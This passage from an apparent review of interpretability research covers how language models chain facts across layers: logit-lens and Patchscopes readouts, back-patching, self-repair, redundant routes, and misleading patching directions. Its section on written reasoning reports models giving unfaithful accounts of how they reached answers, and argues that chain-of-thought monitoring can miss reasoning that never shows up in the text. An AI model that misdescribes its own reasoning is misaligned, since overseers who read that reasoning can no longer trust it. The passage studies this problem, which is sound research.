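| Film's director, then birth year | *Cape Fear* | Martin Scorsese | 1942 |
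| Landmark's country, then capital | Taq-i Kisra | Iraq | Baghdad |
| Add 100, then double | 922 | 1022 | 2044 |

The prompts gave ten pairs of inputs and final answers, followed by a new input. They did not describe the steps, because Khandelwal and Pavlick wanted to avoid pushing the model towards a step-by-step solution. Questions such as the Dallas one name the relations, so direct answers may be more common in this experiment than with ordinary questions.

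The main model was the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Even when it could do each step separately, it failed the combined task in 20% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. The analysis of how it succeeded used only examples where it got both the separate steps and the combined answer right. Twelve tasks had at least ten such examples.

They applied the logit lens at every layer to all the tokens of the new input and recorded the middle step's best reciprocal rank. In the antonym task, the English antonym peaked clearly between the input word and the Spanish answer. In the film task, the director's name did not become visible before the birth year. Among arithmetic tasks with the same structure, the middle step was visible in only some.

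In 82% of individual examples, the best reciprocal rank was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Khandelwal and Pavlick take this split as a sign of two mechanisms, one that works through the middle step and one that goes directly to the answer. However, the scale exaggerates the split. A score of at least 0.5 means first or second place, and a score below 0.1 means eleventh or lower, so only ranks three to ten count as intermediate. In a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, few words will fall in that range even if visibility varies smoothly.

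The visibility of the middle step was only weakly related to accuracy across tasks (r² = 0.22, meaning a linear fit explains 22% of the variation in accuracy). The middle step was also visible in many examples where the combined answer was wrong. A visible middle step is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer.

Khandelwal and Pavlick warn that their methods decode only some of the relevant structure, and this matters most for the film task. Because the logit lens decodes single tokens, they represented each concept by its first token. For Scorsese, that would be something like "Martin", which fits many other people. An antonym is usually a single common word. The director may therefore be harder to detect than the antonym even if the model computes both. The model may also have used an intermediate step they did not look for, such as the film's release date, which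 gives a rough idea of when the director was born.

They also used patching, copying an activation from a task such as antonym-then-German into antonym-then-Spanish with a different input word. On their measure, the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95, and the Spanish translation of the other word's antonym rose by 0.20. The German answer rose by 0.24, so the activation carried the antonym along with either the finished German answer or the instruction to translate into German. Patching had less effect on examples without a visible middle step, which supports the claim that the model treats them differently. But they report no patching test for the film task, and no other task in the set starts by finding a director, so the evidence that the model skips the director comes only from readouts.

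Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, found a more uniform pattern. They used the logit lens on 15 two-step tasks, such as finding a country's capital and writing it in lower case. The intermediate answer typically peaked in the middle layers before the final answer overtook it. Their choice of tasks may explain the difference. The tasks combined steps of clearly different kinds, and in many of them the intermediate answer was a single word. They acknowledge that this design helps to separate the steps.

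### How geometry could make the middle step unnecessary

Khandelwal and Pavlick also proposed a reason why some tasks might need no middle step. A model starts with a vector e(x) for the input, its embedding, and scores each possible answer against a vector u(y) from the unembedding. Suppose that in some task the two are always separated by roughly the same vector t:

u(g(f(x))) ≈ e(x) + t

This relationship is called a translation, in the geometric sense. In an invented example with two numbers per vector, Dallas is at (1, 4) and Austin at (6, 5), while Oakland is at (3, 1) and Sacramento at (8, 2). Adding (5, 1) to each city's vector gives the vector for its state's capital. The vector (5, 1) depends on the task but not on the city, so a layer that adds it can produce the right answer without looking up a state. If no single vector works for all the cities, the model needs some other method,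 such as retrieving the state first.

To measure this, they fitted a translation for each task on 100 examples and applied it to the rest. They scored the fit by the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual answer vectors, which is 1 when the two point the same way. Tasks with a better fit tended to have a middle step with lower average visibility, with an r² of 0.65. In four other models, r² ranged from 0.61 to 0.75.

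The correlation is strong, but it covers only twelve tasks for the main model, and three of those are the antonym task with different target languages. It also doesn't show that the model answers by adding t. A translation can score well without identifying the right answer if all the answers have similar vectors. This may happen with birth years, because one fixed vector could lie fairly close to all of them. The fit of the second step alone predicted visibility almost as well (r² of 0.51), as we might expect if the type of answer were partly responsible. When Khandelwal and Pavlick measured visibility with a version of Patchscopes instead, the r² fell to 0.30, so the result depends partly on the readout.

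Similar geometry could affect swaps. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* considers a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne. A model might link champagne to a general direction for French things, determine separately that the answer should be a capital, and add the two to get Paris. Swapping France for another country could then change the answer even if France was not an intermediate step. The reviewer thinks this is unlikely in the Claude models, because swapping the intermediate concept worked at layers where swapping the answer was much less effective. But in a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. The reviewer suspects that the test questions were too easy and included pairs, such as France and Paris, that are related in this linear way.

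### First hops that come too late

A model can also retrieve the intermediate concept and still fail. Biran and colleagues compared questions that models answered correctly with questions they got wrong despite knowing both facts. They used Patchscopes to look for the intermediate concept in each question. For example, in "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they looked for John Lennon at the last token of "Imagine". They found the intermediate concept at that position in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it answered correctly.

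They suspected that some failures were a matter of timing. The later layers have to find Lennon's spouse, but they may not store that fact. To test this, they introduced back-patching, which takes an activation from a later layer and puts it into an earlier layer at the same token:

h_target ← h_source, where the target layer comes before the source layer

The model then continues from the target layer, so the representation of Lennon passes through layers that had already run before it became available. The activation comes from the same prompt, so it does not bring in the answer from outside. The table shows how often this corrected a wrong answer and the average layer at which the intermediate concept first became readable.

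| Model | Layers | First readable, correct answers | First readable, wrong answers | Corrected by patching "Imagine" | Corrected by patching the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
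| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

The readouts give only limited support for the timing account. The intermediate concept appeared later on wrong answers in four of the six models, but earlier in the other two. Only LLaMA 3 8B had a large delay relative to its depth. For that model, Biran and colleagues also found signs that information left the "Imagine" token too early. When the model answered correctly, important information began moving to the last token at layer 10.2 on average, after Lennon had appeared. When it failed, the movement began at layer 7.5, well before Lennon appeared. However, they used a looser criterion for the failures, which could make the movement seem earlier. They counted any change in the output after blocking attention, whereas for correct answers they counted only changes that made the answer wrong.

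The back-patching results are more persuasive, but they show what is possible with the best choice of layers for each question. Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some corrections may be due to chance, especially when a question has few plausible answers. They also report that back-patching kept 100% of correct answers correct, but under the same rule this requires only one pair per question that leaves the answer correct. Choosing a pair on half the questions and testing it on the rest would give a fairer estimate.

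Liu and colleagues instead think that back-patching strengthens the recall of the final answer in the early layers and need not give the model another chance at the second hop. To help decide between the two accounts, a researcher could take a run that back-patching has corrected and replace Lennon with another performer in the patched activation. If the model then names that performer's spouse, the correction used the intermediate concept.

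The table also suggests looking for a missing concept in earlier layers. Across correct and wrong answers, the intermediate concept first became readable, on average, between 14% and 37% of the way through the six models. Barez and colleagues give the informative range of the Jacobian lens as roughly 38% to 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the concept becomes readable at similar depths in Claude, the lens could miss the layers where the first hop takes place and show the concept only if it persists into later layers.

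### Answers that appear before the first step

If a model works through a chain in order, the first intermediate concept should become readable before the answer. Liu and colleagues tested this on two-, three- and four-hop questions from MQuAKE, keeping only those where the model got the full answer and each individual fact right. They applied Patchscopes at each layer and recorded the earliest layer where each concept appeared. The table compares the first intermediate concept, read at the last token of the question's subject, with the final answer, read at the last token of the prompt.

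| Model and hops | First intermediate concept | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, two hops | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B, three hops | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, four hops | 5.61 | 4.24 |
| GPT-J, two hops | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J, three hops | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J, four hops | 5.37 | 9.47 |

In Llama 3, the answer to four-hop questions became readable at layer 4.24 on average, before the first intermediate concept at layer 5.61. For two-hop questions and for GPT-J, the intermediate concept came first on average, as expected. But in Llama 3 the answer often came first even in individual two-hop questions, and it did so more often as chains got longer. Among the questions where both concepts were readable, the answer came first in 37.2% of two-hop questions, 46.0% of three-hop questions and 69.8% of four-hop questions.

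If the answer is present at layer 4 and the model does not compute the first intermediate concept until layer 5 or 6, the model cannot have derived that early answer from the concept. The early answer has at least four possible interpretations.

The answer may appear before the first concept only because of noise. Liu and colleagues warn that Patchscopes can produce random text from shallow layers, often including common countries and cities, and these may match the answer by chance. Recording the earliest match makes this worse, since every layer adds another chance of a false match. The researchers tried to reduce this noise by keeping only the 10% of generated texts most similar to the question. When they chose these texts across the whole dataset, the gap in Llama 3 shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17, with the answer at layer 5.76 and the first concept at 5.93. When they chose them separately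 for each question, the gap was 0.78 layers. The answer still came first with both filters, but the filters could also keep a false match if the answer is common and fits the topic. A better control would count how often the same answer appears when the activation comes from an unrelated question.

The early answer could also be a guess that later layers confirm or replace. To test whether early activity mattered, Liu and colleagues added noise to the subject's embedding, copied single activations from that run into the normal one, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, changing the shallow layers at the last few tokens had a larger effect than changing the subject token, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, changing those layers had much less effect than changing the subject token. The early answer therefore seems to contribute little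 to the final prediction in Llama 3, which is also the model with the reversed averages.

A shortcut would make the answer available early and might also affect the prediction. Ju and colleagues found that subjects and answers in MQuAKE often appear together in training text, and requiring the model to answer each single-fact question correctly doesn't remove these associations. If shortcuts explain the reversal, the reversal should be rarer for subjects and answers that never appear together. The answer should also disappear from the early layers when a researcher deletes the subject. If it stays, the model is probably predicting it from the remaining wording of the question.

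Liu and colleagues prefer a fourth explanation, parallel recall, in which the model recalls many likely concepts at once, at different tokens and layers, and attention in deeper layers then selects the relevant ones. On this view, a step-by-step chain is only the most likely of several routes. Parallel recall would explain why concepts from different hops appear together in the early layers, but so would noise or shortcuts. The researchers call their interpretation of the early answers a hypothesis.

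Noise and weak early guesses seem the most likely explanations of Llama 3's reversed average, because the gap is small after filtering and the early activity has little effect. The results still count against any theory in which each hop has its own layers and always finishes before the next begins. They don't show that Llama 3 answers four-hop questions without the intermediate concepts, since its final prediction could depend on a chain that finishes much later.

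### What the order of layers can prove

The order in which concepts appear across layers can rule out one concept producing another. If Texas is absent from every token until layer 15, it cannot have produced a representation of "Austin" at layer 10. But a readout only shows when a concept first became readable, and the model may have represented Texas in another form since layer 5. Even if Texas did first appear after "Austin", it could still strengthen "Austin" in later layers, so the final answer might depend on it.

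Finding the intermediate concept before the answer does not prove that the model used it. If Texas appears at layer 10 and "Austin" at layer 20, the model may have used the state to find the capital, or it may have recalled the state as a by-product while a slower process produced the answer without using it.

Comparing when concepts become readable at a single token can give the wrong order. In LLaMA 3 70B, Biran and colleagues found Lennon at "Imagine" at layer 27.1 on average and the answer, Yoko Ono, at the last token at layer 30.7. Lennon did not become readable at the last token until layer 35.2, so someone who examined only that token would conclude that the answer came first. The same was true of two of their other models.

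Steps can also overlap. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) tracked concepts through long chains in a model that repeats its layers. In a selected set of chains, the representation of the next concept grew while the current one was still present, but did not become stronger than the current one during the period examined. The layer where one step ends and the next begins therefore depends on the threshold a researcher picks.

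An intervention can test the order of steps without a readout. Yang and colleagues gave models five examples of a two-step task, such as turning "fast" into "Slow", and then blocked attention to the examples from a chosen layer onwards. When the block started at an early layer, models often gave an intermediate answer, such as "slow" without the capital letter, but when it started later, they gave the full answer. This shows that the models picked up the antonym rule before the capitalization rule, but not that they applied the rules in that order to the new word.

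For the Dallas question, a better test is to swap the state and the capital at different layers, as Gurnee and colleagues did with their two-hop prompts. If the Texas swap stops changing the answer before the "Austin" swap starts to change it, the model used the state before it computed the capital, regardless of which a readout showed first.

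## When a chain and a direct route act together

A model that uses Texas to get from Dallas to Austin may also link Dallas to Austin directly, as Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to do in the Dallas circuit. Because the model may use both routes, it is more useful to ask how much each contributes and what happens to one when the other fails than to ask which one the model uses.

An average over many questions can hide which routes the model uses on each one. Suppose that swapping the state reproduces 60% of the effect of changing the city, averaged over 100 cities. The model may use only the chain for 60 cities and only the direct route for the other 40, or it may use both routes for all 100.

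### The answer as a sum over paths

Liu and colleagues describe the mixture with a formula. The probability of answer y to question x is

P(y | x) = Σ P(path | x) P(y | path, x)

where the sum covers every path from the question to the answer. The first factor is the weight of a path, and the second is the probability that this path leads to y. Liu and colleagues single out a hop-by-hop path and a direct path, and group all the others together. For the hop-by-hop path, the second factor is itself a product, with one probability for each hop.

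In an invented example, the chain has a weight of 0.7, finds Texas with probability 0.98, and gets from Texas to Austin with probability 0.95. The direct route has a weight of 0.3 and leads to Austin with probability 0.80. The total is

P("Austin") = 0.7 × 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 ≈ 0.89

This is ordinary probability theory, and it holds whenever exactly one path produces each answer. In a forward pass, however, all the layers run every time, nothing in them picks a path at random, and both routes can raise the score of "Austin" at once. The weight of 0.7 therefore does not measure how often anything happens inside the model.

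The formula also takes a weighted average of the routes' probabilities, whereas the model adds their contributions to the residual stream as scores and then converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible answers, which start with equal scores, and each route raises the score of "Austin" by 1 relative to the other answer. Either route alone would give "Austin" a probability of 73%, and both together would give it 88%. The formula would give 73% whatever the weights, because it would be averaging 73% with 73%.

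Even if the paths were exclusive, a researcher could not determine their weights from the model's answer. A probability of 0.90 could come from two equally weighted paths with success probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85, or from paths with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and success probabilities of 0.95 and 0.45. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to change one path without altering the other's weight or success. Liu and colleagues recognised part of this problem. Adding noise to the subject can change which paths the model follows, so they inserted single noisy activations into an otherwise normal run, hoping to leave the weights unchanged. They do not estimate the weights.

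The formula makes more sense for a collection of questions, if the model answers each one by a single path. P(path | x) is then the share of questions of type x that the model answers by that path.

### Redundancy and the two-by-two test

This table shows invented probabilities of "Austin" for a hypothetical model that has both routes. We assume a researcher can block either route cleanly.

| | Direct route works | Direct route blocked |
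|---|---|---|
| Chain works | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Chain blocked | 0.85 | 0.05 |

Blocking only the chain through Texas lowers the probability by 0.05, and blocking only the direct route lowers it by 0.02. A researcher who ran just one of these tests might conclude that the model hardly uses the blocked route. But blocking both routes lowers the probability by 0.85, far more than the 0.07 that the separate drops add up to. Each route is nearly enough by itself, so blocking one shows little about how much the model uses either.

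The fourth cell makes the redundancy visible. The chain is worth 0.05 when the direct route works and 0.88 − 0.05 = 0.83 when it does not. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

interaction = 0.90 − 0.85 − 0.88 + 0.05 = −0.78

If the routes contributed independently, the interaction would be zero. It is negative here because each route matters much less while the other is working. The interaction is positive when the model needs both routes, for example when it must combine the state with the request for a capital.

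These numbers also rule out a simple version of the path formula. If blocking a route only removed its term from the sum, blocking both would leave 0.90 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.83, but it leaves 0.05. If the remaining route instead took over all the weight, the normal probability would lie between 0.85 and 0.88, but it is 0.90.

A researcher who wants one number for each route can average its effect over the two conditions. That gives 0.44 for the chain and 0.41 for the direct route, which add up to the full 0.85. This average, called the Shapley value, divides the credit fairly, but it doesn't show that either route alone could produce nearly all of the effect.

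The interaction depends on the scale, because probabilities cannot rise above 1. Suppose that "Austin" has log-odds of −3 with both routes blocked, where log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), and that each route always adds 5. The probability is then 0.05 with neither route, 0.88 with one and 0.999 with both. Blocking one route lowers it by 0.12 and blocking both lowers it by 0.95, although the routes do not affect each other. Repeating the calculation in log-odds helps check whether an interaction is only a result of using probabilities. In the table above, the chain adds 0.46 to the log-odds when the direct route works and 4.94 when it is blocked, so that interaction is not just a result of the scale.

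The table does not show why the routes overlap. Both may run at full strength in every forward pass, with later layers not using the surplus. Or the direct route may normally be weak and become stronger only when the chain is blocked. A researcher can distinguish these cases by measuring how much the direct route adds to the score of "Austin" before and after blocking the chain.

### Self-repair

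Language models compensate for damage in this way. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 prompts about single facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. It measured each layer's importance in two ways. First, it calculated how much the layer's own output added to the score of the model's top answer. Then it replaced that output with outputs from other prompts and measured how far the score fell.

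The fall should be at least as large as the layer's own contribution, since ablating a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it. For most layers, it was smaller. In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLP layers also compensated, because they normally lower the leading answer's score and lowered it less once an earlier layer had stopped raising it.

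McGrath and colleagues calculated the total compensation by adding up the changes in all later layers' contributions. For ablations in the middle of the model, compensation restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, removing a layer that adds 2 points would lower the final score by 0.6 points.

They give a toy model that shows how far an ablation can mislead. Let u be the information that the answer needs, x a component that normally supplies it, and y the output:

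y = x + f(x, u), where f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

Here f is a backup that is inactive while x works. Setting x to zero activates the backup, so y equals u before and after the ablation. The measured effect is zero, even though x supplied the whole answer in the normal run.

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the output should then be attributed to the component that normally acts or the one that takes over. Whether a model used Texas depends on what happened in the normal run. A researcher can estimate Texas's contribution in that run by ablating it while holding the later components at their normal values, which prevents them from compensating. Gurnee and colleagues relied on a similar idea when they used a clamp to stop later layers from writing a swapped concept back.

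Researchers had seen backup components in the small model GPT-2 and suspected that they came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The DeepMind model was trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require it. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break components and so favor models with backups, but they call this conjecture. Their experiments ablated whole layers and involved only single facts. The results show that self-repair could explain a failed ablation of Texas, but not how often this happens on two-hop questions.

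*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect in undamaged models. It compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbours was about −0.2, which means that the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first wrote if their vectors are of equal length. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average, and GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the effect.

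Patrawala and colleagues also intervened on the earlier layer and found that the next one adjusted the strength of its correction to match. Ablating a layer should therefore also weaken the next layer's correction, which makes the ablated layer look less important than its output suggests. They propose that layers add candidate features and that the following layers remove the unsuitable ones. If so, a concept that a readout shows after only one layer may be a candidate that the next layer removes.

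### Several groups of neurons for one effect

Redundancy can also exist within a single route. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied this in three open models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using two-hop chains such as the one from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. For each chain, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with those from the first-hop question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The model then preferred the intermediate concept to the correct answer in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

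Twelve neurons have 2¹² = 4,096 possible subsets, few enough to test them all. On the *Lion King* chain, the smallest subset that changed the answer to Simba had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone, so a researcher who had found only one of them might have taken it for the mechanism.

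Yavuz also calculated the interaction for every pair of neurons:

I(i, j) = Δ({i, j}) − Δ({i}) − Δ({j})

where Δ is the drop in the correct answer's lead over the intermediate concept. This is the two-by-two test with neurons in place of routes. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs had an interaction above the threshold, so a redundancy as strong as the one in the invented table was rare between single neurons. The selection may have contributed to this, because Yavuz picked neurons by their measured or estimated individual effects. A neuron that acts only as a backup has little effect until another one fails, and the search could easily have missed it.

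Activations from a different two-hop question also removed most of the correct answer's lead in the typical case, so part of the effect was general disruption. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the neurons represent Simba as an intermediate step to Scar, so Yavuz does not claim that they represent only the intermediate concept.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) conclude that language models also recall single facts through several paths, which people can interpret. They switched off neurons and usually had to change many before a model got a fact wrong. They also used the Jacobian lens to translate what each neuron adds to the output, and found that the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program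 John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel.

In the Dallas question, the model could get from Dallas to Texas by several paths at once. If an experimenter removed one of them, the model might still represent Texas and give the same answer, and the experimenter could mistake this for a direct association between Dallas and the answer.

### Several candidates for the intermediate concept

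A chain may also include more than one intermediate concept at the same step. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, use the example of asking a model for the first letter of the colour of a common banana. They propose that the model activates yellow, brown and green to different degrees, rather than settling on yellow, and that the second hop acts on all three together, activating "y", "b" and "g" to matching degrees.

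They tested the idea on 6,547 questions about the countries where celebrities were born, using four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The questions were of 14 types, such as the country's capital or its telephone code. At each layer, they used the logit lens to get a score for each of 117 countries, which gives a vector A₁. They then fitted a matrix Q₂ for each type of question to predict the final scores of all the possible answers:

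A₂ ≈ Q₂ A₁

The matrix depends on the type of question but not on the celebrity, so it acts as a second hop that works for any country. From about two thirds of the way through the models, it explained on average more than half of the variation in the final scores (R² above 0.5). For the first digit of the telephone code, R² reached 0.86 in Llama 2 13B. On average, the countries' scores in the middle layers predicted the final answers better than the answers' own scores in those layers did.

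Shalev and colleagues then applied the matrices, without refitting them, to questions about 100 invented people. The same relationship held, although there was no correct country for any of these people. A model may therefore go through the same kind of step when it guesses as when it knows the answer.

Shalev and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. A prompt about a banana could activate "yellow" and "y" separately. They argue that this is less plausible when several colours and their initials appear in the same order of strength. But a name that sounds Spanish or Mexican could activate both countries and, by separate associations, both capitals, in the same order. Suppressing only Mexico would help distinguish the explanations. If the countries produce the answers, the score of "Mexico City" should fall while the score of "Madrid" stays about the same.

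If several candidates are active, removing the strongest should reveal the next one. When Arora and colleagues removed the cluster for Dallas and Texas in Llama 3.1 8B, "Oklahoma" rose, which fits this prediction. Oklahoma may already have been a weak candidate, or the model may have switched to a neighbouring state only after the removal.

### Written reasoning as another chain

When a model writes out its steps before it answers, the text forms one more possible chain from the question to the answer. The path formula holds exactly if each possible text counts as one path, because the model produces one text at a time. But the second factor, P(y | text, x), still depends on the question x, because the model can read the question while it writes the answer. Its internal routes therefore remain available, and the written steps may make no difference.

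A model can also describe a method that it did not use. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Lindsey and colleagues traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used features that work like a lookup table, such as one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, together with features that calculate the sum. A rough total cannot distinguish 95 from 94 or 96, so the model has to combine it with something more exact. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

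The model calculated internally through a mixture of parallel routes but wrongly described its method as a single chain. It wrote that description in response to a separate request, so the case does not show that steps written before an answer have no effect on it.

In another case from Lindsey and colleagues, the model wrote its steps before its answer. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but its attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to find an intermediate value, 0.8, that would produce 4. The hint had determined the written step, so the order of the derivation did not match the causal order.

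Barez and colleagues also describe models that correct errors without mentioning them. A model may calculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 a few lines later. The 13 cannot have come from the written 16, so the model must have found it by some other route.

### When written steps carry the answer

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often a wrong written step changes the answer. They started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. Some alterations changed a number or operation, and others inserted a false claim or ruled out the correct option. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer.

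The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B over 21,238 continuations. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Questions | Accuracy before the change | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
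| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model followed the error more often on questions that were harder for it. The three sets are not entirely comparable, because only GSM8K had altered numbers. The 29 MMLU subjects provide a better comparison, since they share one format and one set of alterations. Gemma followed the error in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts.

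Jia and Mu also tested the missing combinations of task and alteration. False statements in GSM8K solutions led to wrong answers in 6.5% of cases, while altered numbers in a multi-step arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard did so in 64.5%. They attribute 98.8% of the variation explained by their statistical model to task difficulty and 0.8% to the type of alteration. Their own figures suggest that the type can matter more than this. In the same arithmetic task, false statements had led to wrong answers in at most 24.2% of cases. Altered numbers were slightly less harmful than false statements in GSM8K but far more harmful in the harder task, so the effect of the type depended on the difficulty.

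The split between continuations that ignored the error and those that corrected it is unreliable. A second language model sorted the continuations. Among those it judged not to have followed the error, the share it labeled as ignoring the error went from 4.0% to 89.2% when its instructions were reworded. The share it labeled as following the error did not depend on the wording. But when human annotators checked a sample from BIG-Bench Hard that had been labeled as following the error, they reclassified 40% as ignoring it, so the figure of 40.9% may be too high.

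Jia and Mu call written steps decorative when the model can ignore an error in them. Redundancy could also explain this, because altering one step is a single ablation that leaves the question and the earlier steps available. The model might rely on a correct step in normal use and recalculate only when the step looks wrong, much as later layers compensate for an ablated layer. Removing all the written steps can have a much larger effect. GPT-4o, for example, failed most of the SOCRATES questions without written reasoning but answered nearly all of them with it.

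A two-by-two test would disturb the written steps and the internal ones, separately and together. Gurnee and colleagues did part of this when they ablated Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did not corrupt its written steps. The ablation harmed performance on school mathematics less when the model wrote out its steps, which suggests that the text could partly replace what the model had lost internally.

Jia and Mu argue that their results create a problem for anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning. On easy tasks the text may have no influence on the answer, and on hard tasks the model may follow an error before a monitor can intervene. More tasks become easy as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which gives it more ways to reach an answer without relying on a written step.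 However, the models that Jia and Mu tested had at most 9 billion parameters. One of them, which had learned from a reasoning model, followed errors less often overall, and how often it did so was less closely linked to task difficulty.

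## How these tests can mislead and how to check them

Redundancy can make a concept look less important than it is, while interventions can make it look more important. When a researcher swaps Texas for California and the model answers "Sacramento", the swap may have activated a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary text, or the method for finding the Texas representation may have supplied the answer. The result can also be misleading if the swapped vector already contains the new answer, or if the test uses a replacement model with pathways that the original lacks.

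### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Researchers often don't know which direction in an activation carries a concept, so they train one. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, adjusts a direction until patching along it produces the answers that a hypothesis predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a direction can change the answer even if the model does not normally use it.

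Patching along a direction v of length 1 replaces only the part of the activation that lies along v:

h′ = h_Dallas + (v · h_Oakland − v · h_Dallas) v

Suppose one component of a model holds two numbers, (−1, 0) for the Dallas question and (1, 0) for the Oakland question. Later layers don't use the first number, and they add 4 points to the score of "Sacramento" for each unit of the second. The second number is 0 for both questions, so the component contributes nothing to either answer. On the Dallas question, the rest of the model puts "Austin" 3 points ahead of "Sacramento".

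With v = (1, 1)/√2, the Oakland activation has a component of 0.71 along v and the Dallas activation has −0.71, so the patch adds 1.41 × v = (1, 1) to the Dallas activation. The result is (0, 1), and "Sacramento" gains 4 points.

| What the researcher patches from Oakland | New activation | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | "Austin" by 3 |
| First number | (1, 0) | "Austin" by 3 |
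| Second number | (−1, 0) | "Austin" by 3 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | "Sacramento" by 1 |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | "Austin" by 3 |

The first number differs between the cities but has no effect on the answer, while the second could affect the answer but never varies. Patching along the diagonal direction uses the difference in the first number to change the second, which changes the answer. Training will find this direction because it selects for any direction that changes the answer. Patching the whole component exposes the problem, because the answer then stays the same.

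MLP layers have many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on later layers. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the layer 8 MLP that was meant to encode which of two names came first in a sentence. The training sentences introduced two people, such as Mary and John, and ended with words like "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model completes with "Mary". They trained another direction in the residual stream after the same layer, then measured how much of the correct name's lead was removed by patching along each direction. If a patch removes more than 100% of the lead, the model favors the wrong name on average.

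| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the part that later components ignore, and patching the whole MLP slightly increased the correct name's lead. The residual stream direction passed both checks. For the first check, the researchers removed the part of this direction that three key attention heads do not read, because no part of the residual stream is ignored by every later component. They also found an effective direction after giving the MLP random weights, which suggests that the MLP's position between two communicating components matters more than what it has learned. They recommend searching in the residual stream, because every earlier component has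 to write to it.

The same problem affects edits to stored facts. Makelov and colleagues found that many ROME edits in the middle layers of GPT2-XL have nearly the same effect as an intervention along a single direction, and that this intervention stops working when the ignored part of that direction is removed. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that does not store the fact, so its success does not show where the model looks the fact up.

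### The published reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that the next layer ignores, so a valid direction can also have a component that the layer ignores.

Their example is a toy network from the original paper that copies its input x. It computes the hidden numbers (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third number carries the input, so (0, 0, 1) is a sound direction. Patching along it from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Removing the part of this direction that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector gives only 1.8, so the sound direction would count as an illusion by this test.

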